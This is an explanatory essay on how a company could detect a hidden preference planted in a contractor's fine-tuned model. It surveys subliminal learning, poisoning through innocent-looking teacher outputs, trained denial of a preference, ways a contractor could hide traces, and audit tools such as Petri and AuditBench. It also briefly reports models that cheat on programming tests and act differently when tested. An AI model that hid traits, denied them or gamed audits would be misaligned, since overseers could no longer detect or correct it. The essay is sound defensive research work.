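If the contractor hands over its training conversations, the food-delivery company no longer has to guess which question brings out the preference. Software can list every brand, person and organisation that the answers mention and count how often each appears. The company can then compare these counts with those from its own past support conversations. If an orange soda appears in 900 of 20,000 training conversations but only 12 of 20,000 real ones, the company has found the topic of the preference, even if nobody had thought to ask about drinks.

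Counting names will miss a slant that doesn't depend on them, such as curt replies to one kind of complaint. The company should therefore also have a language model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample is, and have a person read the ones rated most concerning. It should then trace any that the reader finds suspicious to their suppliers. Suppose one supplier wrote 30% of the conversations but 14 of the 15 suspicious ones. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 200,000 times, so the company would have good reason to question that supplier.

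### Rating a sample of conversations

Lamerton and Roger tried this on the training data of their loyal Qwen models. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models were loyal to had found nothing when they examined the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rated 100 random conversations from each data mix on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then counted how many of the conversations rated 5 were planted and how many were ordinary chatbot conversations.

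| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Planted conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

At the lowest share, a sample of 100 contains about three planted conversations on average. The probability that it contains none is

$$(1-0.03125)^{100} \approx 0.04$$

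Across the three samples, the monitor gave a 5 to nine of roughly 22 planted conversations (about 40%) and to two ordinary conversations in each sample (about 2%). At these rates, a person checking a sample of 1,000 with the lowest share of planted conversations would have about 13 planted and 21 ordinary conversations to read. If only 0.1% of the data were planted, a sample of 10,000 would have more than 200 conversations rated 5, of which about four would be planted. These projections are rough because they rely on nine hits and six false alarms.

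Lamerton and Roger consider a single flagged conversation enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for their data because the planted answers encourage political violence and are immediately recognisable. The monitor would probably give a friendly suggestion to add an orange soda a 1. For the soda model, it would be better to prompt the monitor to identify which product, person or viewpoint each answer favours and whether the customer had asked about it, then tally the results. Lamerton and Roger didn't test a prompt like this. They also warn that attackers may be able to craft training data that evades monitoring entirely, citing research on subliminal learning.

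### How a preference for owls passes through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt that made it prefer owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used the rest to fine-tune a student, a copy of the same original model without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the owl. They found the same effect with harmful traits. Scientific American reports that students trained on numbers from a malicious teacher gave more malicious answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

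Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiment with open-weight models. They kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of them. They then asked 50 questions about animals, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, 50.4% did at the adapter size with the strongest effect. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any adapter size.

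Several controls show that the teacher's preference causes the change. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal prompt don't acquire the preference. The effect fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers, which destroyed their order. It nearly disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o, a model from a different family.

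The last result fits Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Consider a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero. Its score for a certain number is $a+b$, and its score for "owl" is $b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $b$ to 1, which also raises the number's score to 1. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's score for the number. Gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ equally until they add up to 1, so $b$ ends at 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the number's score didn't depend on $b$, the same training would leave the owl score unchanged.

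The general argument has the same structure. Suppose that training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size $\eta$ moves its weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and therefore

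$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The argument shows that one small training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the training text. It does not show how far the student moves. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, whereas in the main experiment only the teacher's prompt changed.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for cases where the teacher's preference comes from a prompt. They found that an animal prompt acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original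 model did not change its answers, and none of these preferences transferred to the student.

### Whether teacher and student need the same base

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning does transfer between different models, though usually much more weakly. Blank and colleagues conclude that it does not, because different models represent the same concept differently. Tang and colleagues used small open models that differed in known ways, and had to pretrain two of them again after discovering that versions they thought were different shared the same starting weights.

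When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of the Pythia students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few students gained far more than that from a teacher with a different base, up to 61 points when both the weights and the data order differed and up to 86 when only the data order did. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Preferences also passed between two model families with different architectures.

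The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of student models, enough to detect effects too small to show up in the 50 questions that Blank and colleagues asked. For the food-delivery company, a teacher model from another family makes transfer through numbers unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on training with an adapter. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when training changes all the model's weights instead, and Blank and colleagues saw it only with adapters. Tang and colleagues, however, found it when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that it is typically absent in such training, but that adapters, penalties that limit how far the model changes, and additional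 data can all strengthen it. The evidence of transfer is therefore strongest for the contractor's method, fine-tuning with an adapter.

The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues' wolf student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. If a company tests the soda model with a different system prompt from the one it deploys, it could miss a preference that its customers would see.

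### Which tokens carry the preference

If the preference sat in a few recognisable tokens, a filter could remove them. *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues later showed that the preference still transfers when training uses only tokens without this link. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, which are those where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving these out of training largely removed the effect.

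The signal seems concentrated in a few tokens. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the five most telling tokens in each sequence accounted for an average of 67% of the measured difference between an owl-loving teacher and a neutral one. But finding divergence tokens requires comparison teachers with other preferences, and an examiner with only the contractor's files doesn't have them.

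It is less clear whether the order of the numbers matters. Cloud and colleagues concluded from their shuffling test that the order carries most of the signal. Tang and colleagues later replaced every number in the data with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, but OLMo students, from another open model family, acquired only 5–36%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the importance of order varies from model to model. If so, a filter designed for one model may not work for another.

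Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a chosen behaviour, regardless of what the text is about. For one Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on only the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest produced the full effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and in an OLMo model, rankings of whole examples were almost useless except for dogs.

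Attribution also needs a behaviour to start from, in this case answers that name the dog, so the food-delivery company can't use it to discover the soda preference. If the company has already found the preference another way, attribution might help identify which supplier's conversations caused it.

### Filters that know what to look for

A buyer would notice number sequences in a customer-service model's training data, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model instructed to favour an entity, such as the United Kingdom, gave short answers to general requests, and the researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to that entity. The remaining answers included definitions and temperature conversions. Student models trained on them still named the entity as their favourite far more often than students trained on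 clean data, even when Gemma 3 wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 was the student.

The team tried 11 defences that work on the data. Some were stronger than any real buyer could use, including a language model that was given the target, the teacher and the method. The table shows the share of about 50 questions on which GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite.

| Target | After removing a random 10% of answers | After filtering by a model that knew the attack | After paraphrasing every answer |
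|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the small increases after filtering could be due to chance. Paraphrasing helped somewhat but left three of the four preferences at 44% or more. The filters based on word counts and language models caught less than 6% of the biased answers, although they removed all the planted examples from a standard backdoor dataset. Even a classifier trained on real examples from the four biased datasets stopped only the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini.

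The results do not show that every biased teacher will produce a biased student, and the strength of the effect was hard to predict. Training on answers from the same Reagan-favouring teacher led Qwen3-14B to name Reagan in 96% of answers, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. None of the targets was a brand, and in the main experiments every training answer came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the data, the share of biased answers mattered more than their number. A set of 5,000 answers with 2,000 biased ones worked about as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share.

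If a hidden preference depends on the share of biased conversations in the training data, a random sample of 100 would contain dozens of them. But neither a person nor a language model could pick them out. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human readers, though they thought the samples looked harmless.

Mixing in trusted data might therefore help. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) replaced up to 20% of a biased teacher's data with the student's own unbiased answers, which weakened the preference but also meant the student learned less of what the teacher was meant to teach. The paper also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training so that the student associates the trait with the instruction instead of adopting it. This worked better when the instruction named the trait more specifically, so it is least useful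 to someone who doesn't know what the trait is.

A company that buys conversations from several independent suppliers can also train models on different sources and check at every step of an answer whether they agree, as *Defense via Consensus* (2026) describes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that consensus methods can keep a trait out of the answers when only a minority of the datasets carry it, but the models trained on those datasets still learn it.

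### When the text contains no signal at all

In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the student trained only on text, either the teacher's own answers or another model's paraphrases of them. A company with the training files therefore had the whole signal, however faint it was. When a student trains on the teacher's full output probabilities, the text alone does not contain the whole signal.

Suppose at some point in a refund conversation, the base model gives the soda's name a probability of 0.00001 and a biased teacher gives it 0.0003. Text sampled from the teacher would contain the name at that point about once in 3,300 conversations, and a keyword filter would remove that conversation. But training a student on the teacher's full probabilities raises the student's probability for the name every time training reaches that point, even though the name never appears in the text.

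The text doesn't have to come from the teacher. Tang and colleagues had the student write continuations of ordinary documents, while the teacher supplied only the probabilities for each next token. They screened the documents and continuations for references to the target animal. The preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and took less training than with sampled numbers. A few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

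Much of this signal lies in the probabilities of the animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the training, the preference fell sharply, but it did not disappear when teacher and student shared a base model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia and Qwen models, where a preference for a token transferred even though the student was trained only on the teacher's relative probabilities for the other tokens. Deleting the soda's name from a saved file of probabilities therefore might not stop the preference from transferring.

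The contractor may not have such a file. For 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full probabilities take up about 2.6 terabytes at two bytes per probability. Some developers keep the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, and others compute the probabilities during training and discard them. The company should therefore ask for access to the teacher, with any system prompt it used, as well as the text.

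### What a data check can catch

| How the preference got in | Would a check of the training text catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Many conversations that recommend the soda | Yes, by counting brands | The supplier's name on each file |
| Conversations with openly harmful answers | Usually, if the sample is large enough | A person to read those rated highest |
| A few planted conversations among many thousands | Only if software searches all of them | Comparing suppliers |
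| Innocent-looking answers from a biased teacher | Probably not, even if the filter knows the target | The teacher's name, version and prompt |
| A teacher's output probabilities | No, because the text need not contain any signal | Access to the teacher |
| Edits to the weights or the chat template | No, because they involve no training text | Comparing the files with the originals |

A dishonest contractor could also hand over clean conversations and withhold the ones that promote the soda. The company can check for this by training its own adapter on the files it received, using its verified copy of the base model and the contractor's settings. Nief and colleagues found that randomness in generating the data affected the result much more than randomness in training, so a preference in the files would probably reappear in the retrained model. If the soda appears in 82% of the delivered model's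 answers about drinks but 8% of the retrained model's, the contractor has probably left something out. If it appears in about 80% of both models' answers, the files are the source, even if nobody can see anything wrong with them. The comparison only works if the company asks both models about drinks.

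## Testing the model through its answers

The food-delivery company can test for a bias about drinks without suspecting one in advance, by asking about every topic its customers might raise. It first asks the suspected model and the base model many broad questions and counts the names in their answers. If a name appears much more often in the suspected model's answers, the company changes only that name in a question and checks whether the answer changes.

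### Broad questions, asked many times

The questions should leave the choice to the model, as in "What goes well with a pizza?" or "Which restaurant would you pick for a birthday?" A hundred questions can cover the menu, the restaurants, payment, delivery and complaints. The company asks both the model and its base each question 20 times, with the system prompt, chat template and sampling settings that its customers will get. It starts a new conversation each time, because a model that has just recommended a drink tends to recommend it again. The test produces 4,000 answers, and software can list the names in them.

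Twenty answers per question are enough to detect a preference as strong as the soda model's. If that model names the orange soda in 16 of its 20 answers to the pizza question and the base model does so in 2, the difference is statistically significant even after the company corrects for all the names and questions it has checked.

Lamerton and Roger found that asking the model whether it favours anything is much less useful. A contractor can also train a model to deny a preference.

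### Swapping one name for another

A high count doesn't show what the model favours, because the contractor's conversations may have taught it to suggest the cheapest cold drink, which happens to be this soda. A matched swap test can separate a preference for this soda from a preference for the cheapest drink by using pairs of messages that are identical except for one name. In the invented example below, a customer describes an order and asks whether to add a particular drink, yes or no. One version names the orange soda and the other names a lemon soda of the same size and price.

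| Answers to 200 pairs | Suspected model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both sodas | 90 | 96 |
| Yes to the orange soda only | 52 | 18 |
| Yes to the lemon soda only | 8 | 16 |
| No to both sodas | 50 | 70 |

Only the pairs with different answers, called discordant pairs, can reveal a preference. The suspected model has 60 of them, and 52 favour the orange soda. If the model were indifferent, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

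$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{60}{k}\frac{1}{2^{60}} \approx 5\times 10^{-9}$$

The base model's split of 18 to 16 could easily be due to chance. Overall, the suspected model answers yes to the orange soda 22 percentage points more often than to the lemon soda, while the base model does so only 1 point more often. The 21-point difference between the models has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Comparing an orange soda with only a lemon soda can't show why the model prefers the orange one. Adding a second orange soda would show whether the model favours the brand or the flavour, and adding several other drinks would show whether it is instead biased against lemon soda.

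The swap also has to take place in a conversation where the preference is active. Lamerton and Roger used the investigator agent Petri to audit their 7-billion-parameter model. When they gave Petri full details of the loyalty, three of its four scores were higher for the real principal than for four substitute politicians. When they gave it the principal's name but not the activation condition, the scores showed no meaningful difference. Similarly, swapping brands in refund complaints would not reveal the soda model's preference.

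### Generating the candidates automatically

Someone still has to think of the names or attributes to swap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for models that decide on job candidates, loans and university applications. The software groups the applications by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which proposes attributes that might sway a biased person, such as gender or writing style. This model never sees the decisions of the model under test. For each attribute, a second model rewrites the applications in two versions that should differ only in that attribute. A third model checks that nothing else has changed, and this check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.

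The model under test then decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the decisions. The software is meant to find only influences that the model doesn't explain, so it drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs in which the two decisions differ.

The software applies the Bonferroni correction across all the attributes it tests. It also checks the results in stages so that it can stop early, but repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. The threshold for stopping is therefore much stricter at first:

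$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

Here $t_s$ is the share of the applications used so far, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\alpha'$ is the 5% false-alarm rate divided by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, $\alpha'$ is 0.0005, so an attribute needs a p-value below about one in a million to count as significant halfway through, and below 0.0005 at the end. The software also drops an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

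Across seven models, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unexplained biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Earlier researchers had already found some of these by hand, such as a tendency to favour women and minority applicants. Among the new ones, QwQ-32B accepted job candidates 4 points more often if they spoke Spanish, which the job didn't require. In one loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 treated a janitor's income of $156,564 as a sign of possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, and as a strength when it described him as African American.

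A third of the confidence intervals for these effects include zero although the tests were significant, probably because the formula for the intervals does not account for the pairing and so makes them too wide. The results were fairly stable. In five runs on one model, the software found a gender bias every time and a preference for fluent English four times, and no run contradicted another.

To test the software on known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct Gemma 3 27B to approve loans when a given attribute was present, reject them when the opposite was true, and never mention the attribute. The software found 34 of 40 such biases and always got the direction right. It missed the other six because the model that looks for explanations wrongly classified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the attribute. In another 40 cases, the researchers instructed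 Gemma to cite the attribute openly, and the software correctly filtered out all of them.

The food-delivery company has a harder task, because the instructed biases were absolute and their attributes came from a list the software had already generated. The 85% therefore measures how well the software confirms a strong bias once it has the right candidate, not how often it generates that candidate.

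Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adapting the method to open-ended answers by counting mentions instead of approvals. The company could have a language model read 30 customer messages and propose products and restaurants to swap. If 3% of messages concern drinks, 30 random ones include none about 40% of the time, so the company should sample from every group of similar messages. It should also switch off the filter for explained choices, since a model that recommends the soda "because it's refreshing" has explained its choice, but the company still doesn't know about the preference.

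### How an investigator agent works

An investigator agent can also propose candidates and, unlike this software, follow up on the model's answers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the best-known one. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a scenario. An auditor model then invents a user, writes a system prompt, simulates any tools the scenario needs and talks to the model under test. If a reply isn't useful, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different message. Finally, a judge model picks out the important passages and scores the conversation on dimensions such as deception.

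Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and a conversation can run to 30 turns. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The built-in scenarios mostly test for harmful conduct. In one, a financial adviser learns that an update will make it push risky investments. In another, a hospital assistant can switch off the system that monitors it. The soda model could go through all of them without recommending a drink. Even if it did recommend one, the judge would have little reason to score the conversation highly, because suggesting orange soda with pizza is neither deceptive nor dangerous. Anthropic presents the seeds and dimensions as examples and encourages users to rewrite them.

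Talaei and colleagues adapted Petri for their Fanta model by writing new instructions and scoring dimensions for preferences, and by having it ask single questions and roll back after each one. Petri still named Fanta in only a third of its sessions. This may be partly because Anthropic found that models are not very good at inventing an overall strategy, so Petri works best with specific instructions. Even without knowing the topic, the company can write one seed for each part of its business and have a model produce variants, which Anthropic found models do well.

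### What happened with 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an investigator agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the subject or the user. One model leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

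The team inserted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved this way. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team used two methods to train them not to. The simpler method used conversations rewritten to remove the admissions. The other, called KTO, also used the original admissions as examples of what not to say. Applying each combination of insertion and concealment methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

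The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and change its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

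| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts written in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts written in bulk | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer begun for it, with prompts written in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
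| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The paper calls the first three tools "scaffolded", meaning that a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the investigator receives all the answers. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Letting the model write the user's message could be particularly useful to the food-delivery company because it can reveal a topic nobody has guessed. The models that praised Anthropic's researchers tended to write messages as users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it through chat alone. If the contractor's training data contained many customers asking about drinks, the soda model might write messages as customers asking about drinks. This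 would not work if the preference came from a teacher's answers to number puzzles.

The Petri summaries, which came from the built-in seeds, changed which behaviours the investigator found. With the summaries, the investigator detected a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 through chat alone. But it detected a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 through chat alone.

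Five of the tools used the model's activations. Two added steering vectors to them, one towards honesty and one towards confession. A sparse autoencoder broke the activations into features with short descriptions, and the logit lens showed which tokens the model ranked as most likely partway through its computation. The fifth tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words.

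These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and trained not to confess with the simpler method. On models trained on conversations and with the same method against confession, the rate stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The activation oracle and steering towards confession did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

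The way a model was trained mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and taught not to confess with the simpler method. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and taught not to confess with KTO. The best tool, text continuation, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

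A contractor who fine-tunes on support conversations produces a model more like those in the harder groups. But several behaviours in AuditBench are subtler than naming the same soda in four out of five answers. The main results also all come from one base model, so they don't reliably predict the success rate on any particular customer-service model.

### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

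Tools often produced evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could make the model continue plain text, it never did so. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those.

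Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. It is much harder to work out a behaviour from a clue than to see that the clue fits a behaviour you already know. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

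Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, a person should read a tool's raw output as well as the agent's conclusions.

### From ten guesses to one conclusion

Counting a run as a success if any of ten guesses is right overstates how useful the agent would be to the food-delivery company, which has to accept or reject one model. If the right guess were equally likely to be anywhere on the list, a company that acted on the first guess would be right in 5.8% of runs with the best tool, not 58.0%, and in 3.6% with chat alone. If the agent ranks its guesses well, the true rates are between these figures and the ten-guess rates. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results also don't measure how often the agent would raise an alarm about a clean model. It would still have to list ten guesses for a clean model, and all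 of them would be wrong.

The company can run a swap test on each of the ten guesses. With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction limits the false-alarm rate of each to 0.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that, if a fifth of the pairs are discordant, 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11.5 points at that rate, and 800 pairs give the same chance of detecting a difference of 5.8 points. The soda model's 22-point difference would be easy to detect. The company should also run the same tests on the base model.

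### Which preferences this finds

Answer-based testing works best on preferences that ordinary customers would encounter. The investigator in AuditBench reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone, because the models displayed them whatever the subject. A strong preference for a particular soda is about as easy to see when the conversation is about drinks.

Testing a model through its answers is much weaker when the behaviour appears only with a particular subject, user or length of conversation. One AuditBench model criticised AI regulation only when the user mentioned specific legislation, and the investigator, using chat alone, found this in 1 of 16 runs. A model that promoted the soda only to customers ordering a children's meal could pass every question in the first round. The company should therefore vary the customer and the order as well as the question, and continue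 some conversations for several turns.

Tests of a model's answers also miss small preferences. A 2-point rise in how often a model recommends a soda hardly matters to one delivery company, but the same rise in hiring or lending could affect many people.

Some preferences don't change which names appear in a model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for certain clients without saying anything against them, and a customer-service model could offer smaller refunds to customers of a disfavoured restaurant. A swap test can find the difference in refunds only if the company thinks to compare them instead of counting names. The company should also look at each model's swap results separately, because comparing the models hides a preference that both have.

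Finally, a model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced countermeasures, along with 70 new scenarios. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The auditor's score on a measure of how closely audits resemble real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, although the models cheated about as often as before. The food-delivery company has its customers' past messages, so it doesn't need to simulate customers. It can remove personal details, change one name at a time and send the messages to both models.

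## Reading the model's internal activations

Testing a model's answers reveals a preference only if one of the questions brings it out. The food-delivery company also has the weights of both models, so it can compare their activations (the numbers they compute while processing text) on texts unrelated to drinks. Fine-tuning changes these activations, and part of the change can appear whatever the text is about.

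### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method for reading such changes the Activation Difference Lens. They give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts:

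$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j}(x)-h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x)\right), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $x$. Suppose the list had only two numbers. On one text, the base model computes (1.0, 2.0) and the fine-tuned model computes (1.3, 2.0). On another, they compute (−0.5, 0.7) and (−0.1, 0.6). The activations vary a lot between the texts, but the differences between the models are similar, at (0.3, 0.0) and (0.4, −0.1), and average (0.35, −0.05). Averaging the differences over 10,000 texts leaves mostly the shift that fine-tuning added to all of them.

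The next step translates this average into words. The logit lens treats the average as the model's final activations and lists the tokens it would make most likely. A second technique, Patchscope, gave clearer results. It inserts the average into a prompt in which the model has to repeat words, so the model tends to output a word that matches the average. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning.

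Finally, Minder and colleagues steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. Software searches for the largest multiple that still gives coherent answers. The steering exaggerates whatever the training added, and the answers start to resemble the training data.

An investigator agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers and had to describe what the model had been fine-tuned to do. It got no hint about the subject. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details. The test covered 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a word-guessing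 game, and one had learned to prefer cats.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences thus helped agents more than asking 50 questions did. But as in AuditBench, every model had something to find, so the figures don't measure false alarms. The advantage also varied by model, and chat-only agents did well on the guessing-game models, which openly explained the game.

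### A preference found without asking about it

The cat model is the most relevant one for the food-delivery company. It is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that acquired its preference through subliminal learning, by training on number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. "Cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens that Patchscope produced from its activation differences. When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included the phrase "cozy cat coffee". The agent identified the preference without sending the model any questions of its own.

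This is a counterexample to the claim by Talaei and colleagues that no method can reliably find such a preference unless the defender knows the topic. Nobody told the agent to consider animals, and the texts behind the activation differences were not chosen to bring up cats. But one success with one animal and one base model doesn't show that the method is reliable, or how often it would find a preference for a soda. The cat model was the only subliminal model in the test, because Minder and colleagues knew of no other open one with a dependable preference. Its training data also came entirely from the biased teacher.

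### Why other training data hides the trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can predict the examples better by keeping cake baking slightly active all the time. They tested this by removing the part of the fine-tuned model's change that lies along $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - \frac{\bar\delta \cdot \left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\right)}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta$$

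In all three models they tested, this worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. In two of them it improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift helps only with the fine-tuning data.

The explanation also suggests how to hide the trace. Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in ordinary pretraining text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts greatly weakened the trace, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged more than a grade of 2. Of the three small models tested, one Llama model learned the false facts noticeably less well because of the mixing, but the other two lost much less. A contractor can therefore hide a preference this way fairly easily, and an honest contractor may mix in ordinary data for unrelated reasons. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind used to make a general chat model, left little or no readable trace.

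Some information about harmful training data can still be recovered when that data is mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied the Activation Difference Lens to models trained half on harmful advice and half on ordinary chat. The average grade was 2, which in that test meant the agent had identified the subject, such as risky financial advice.

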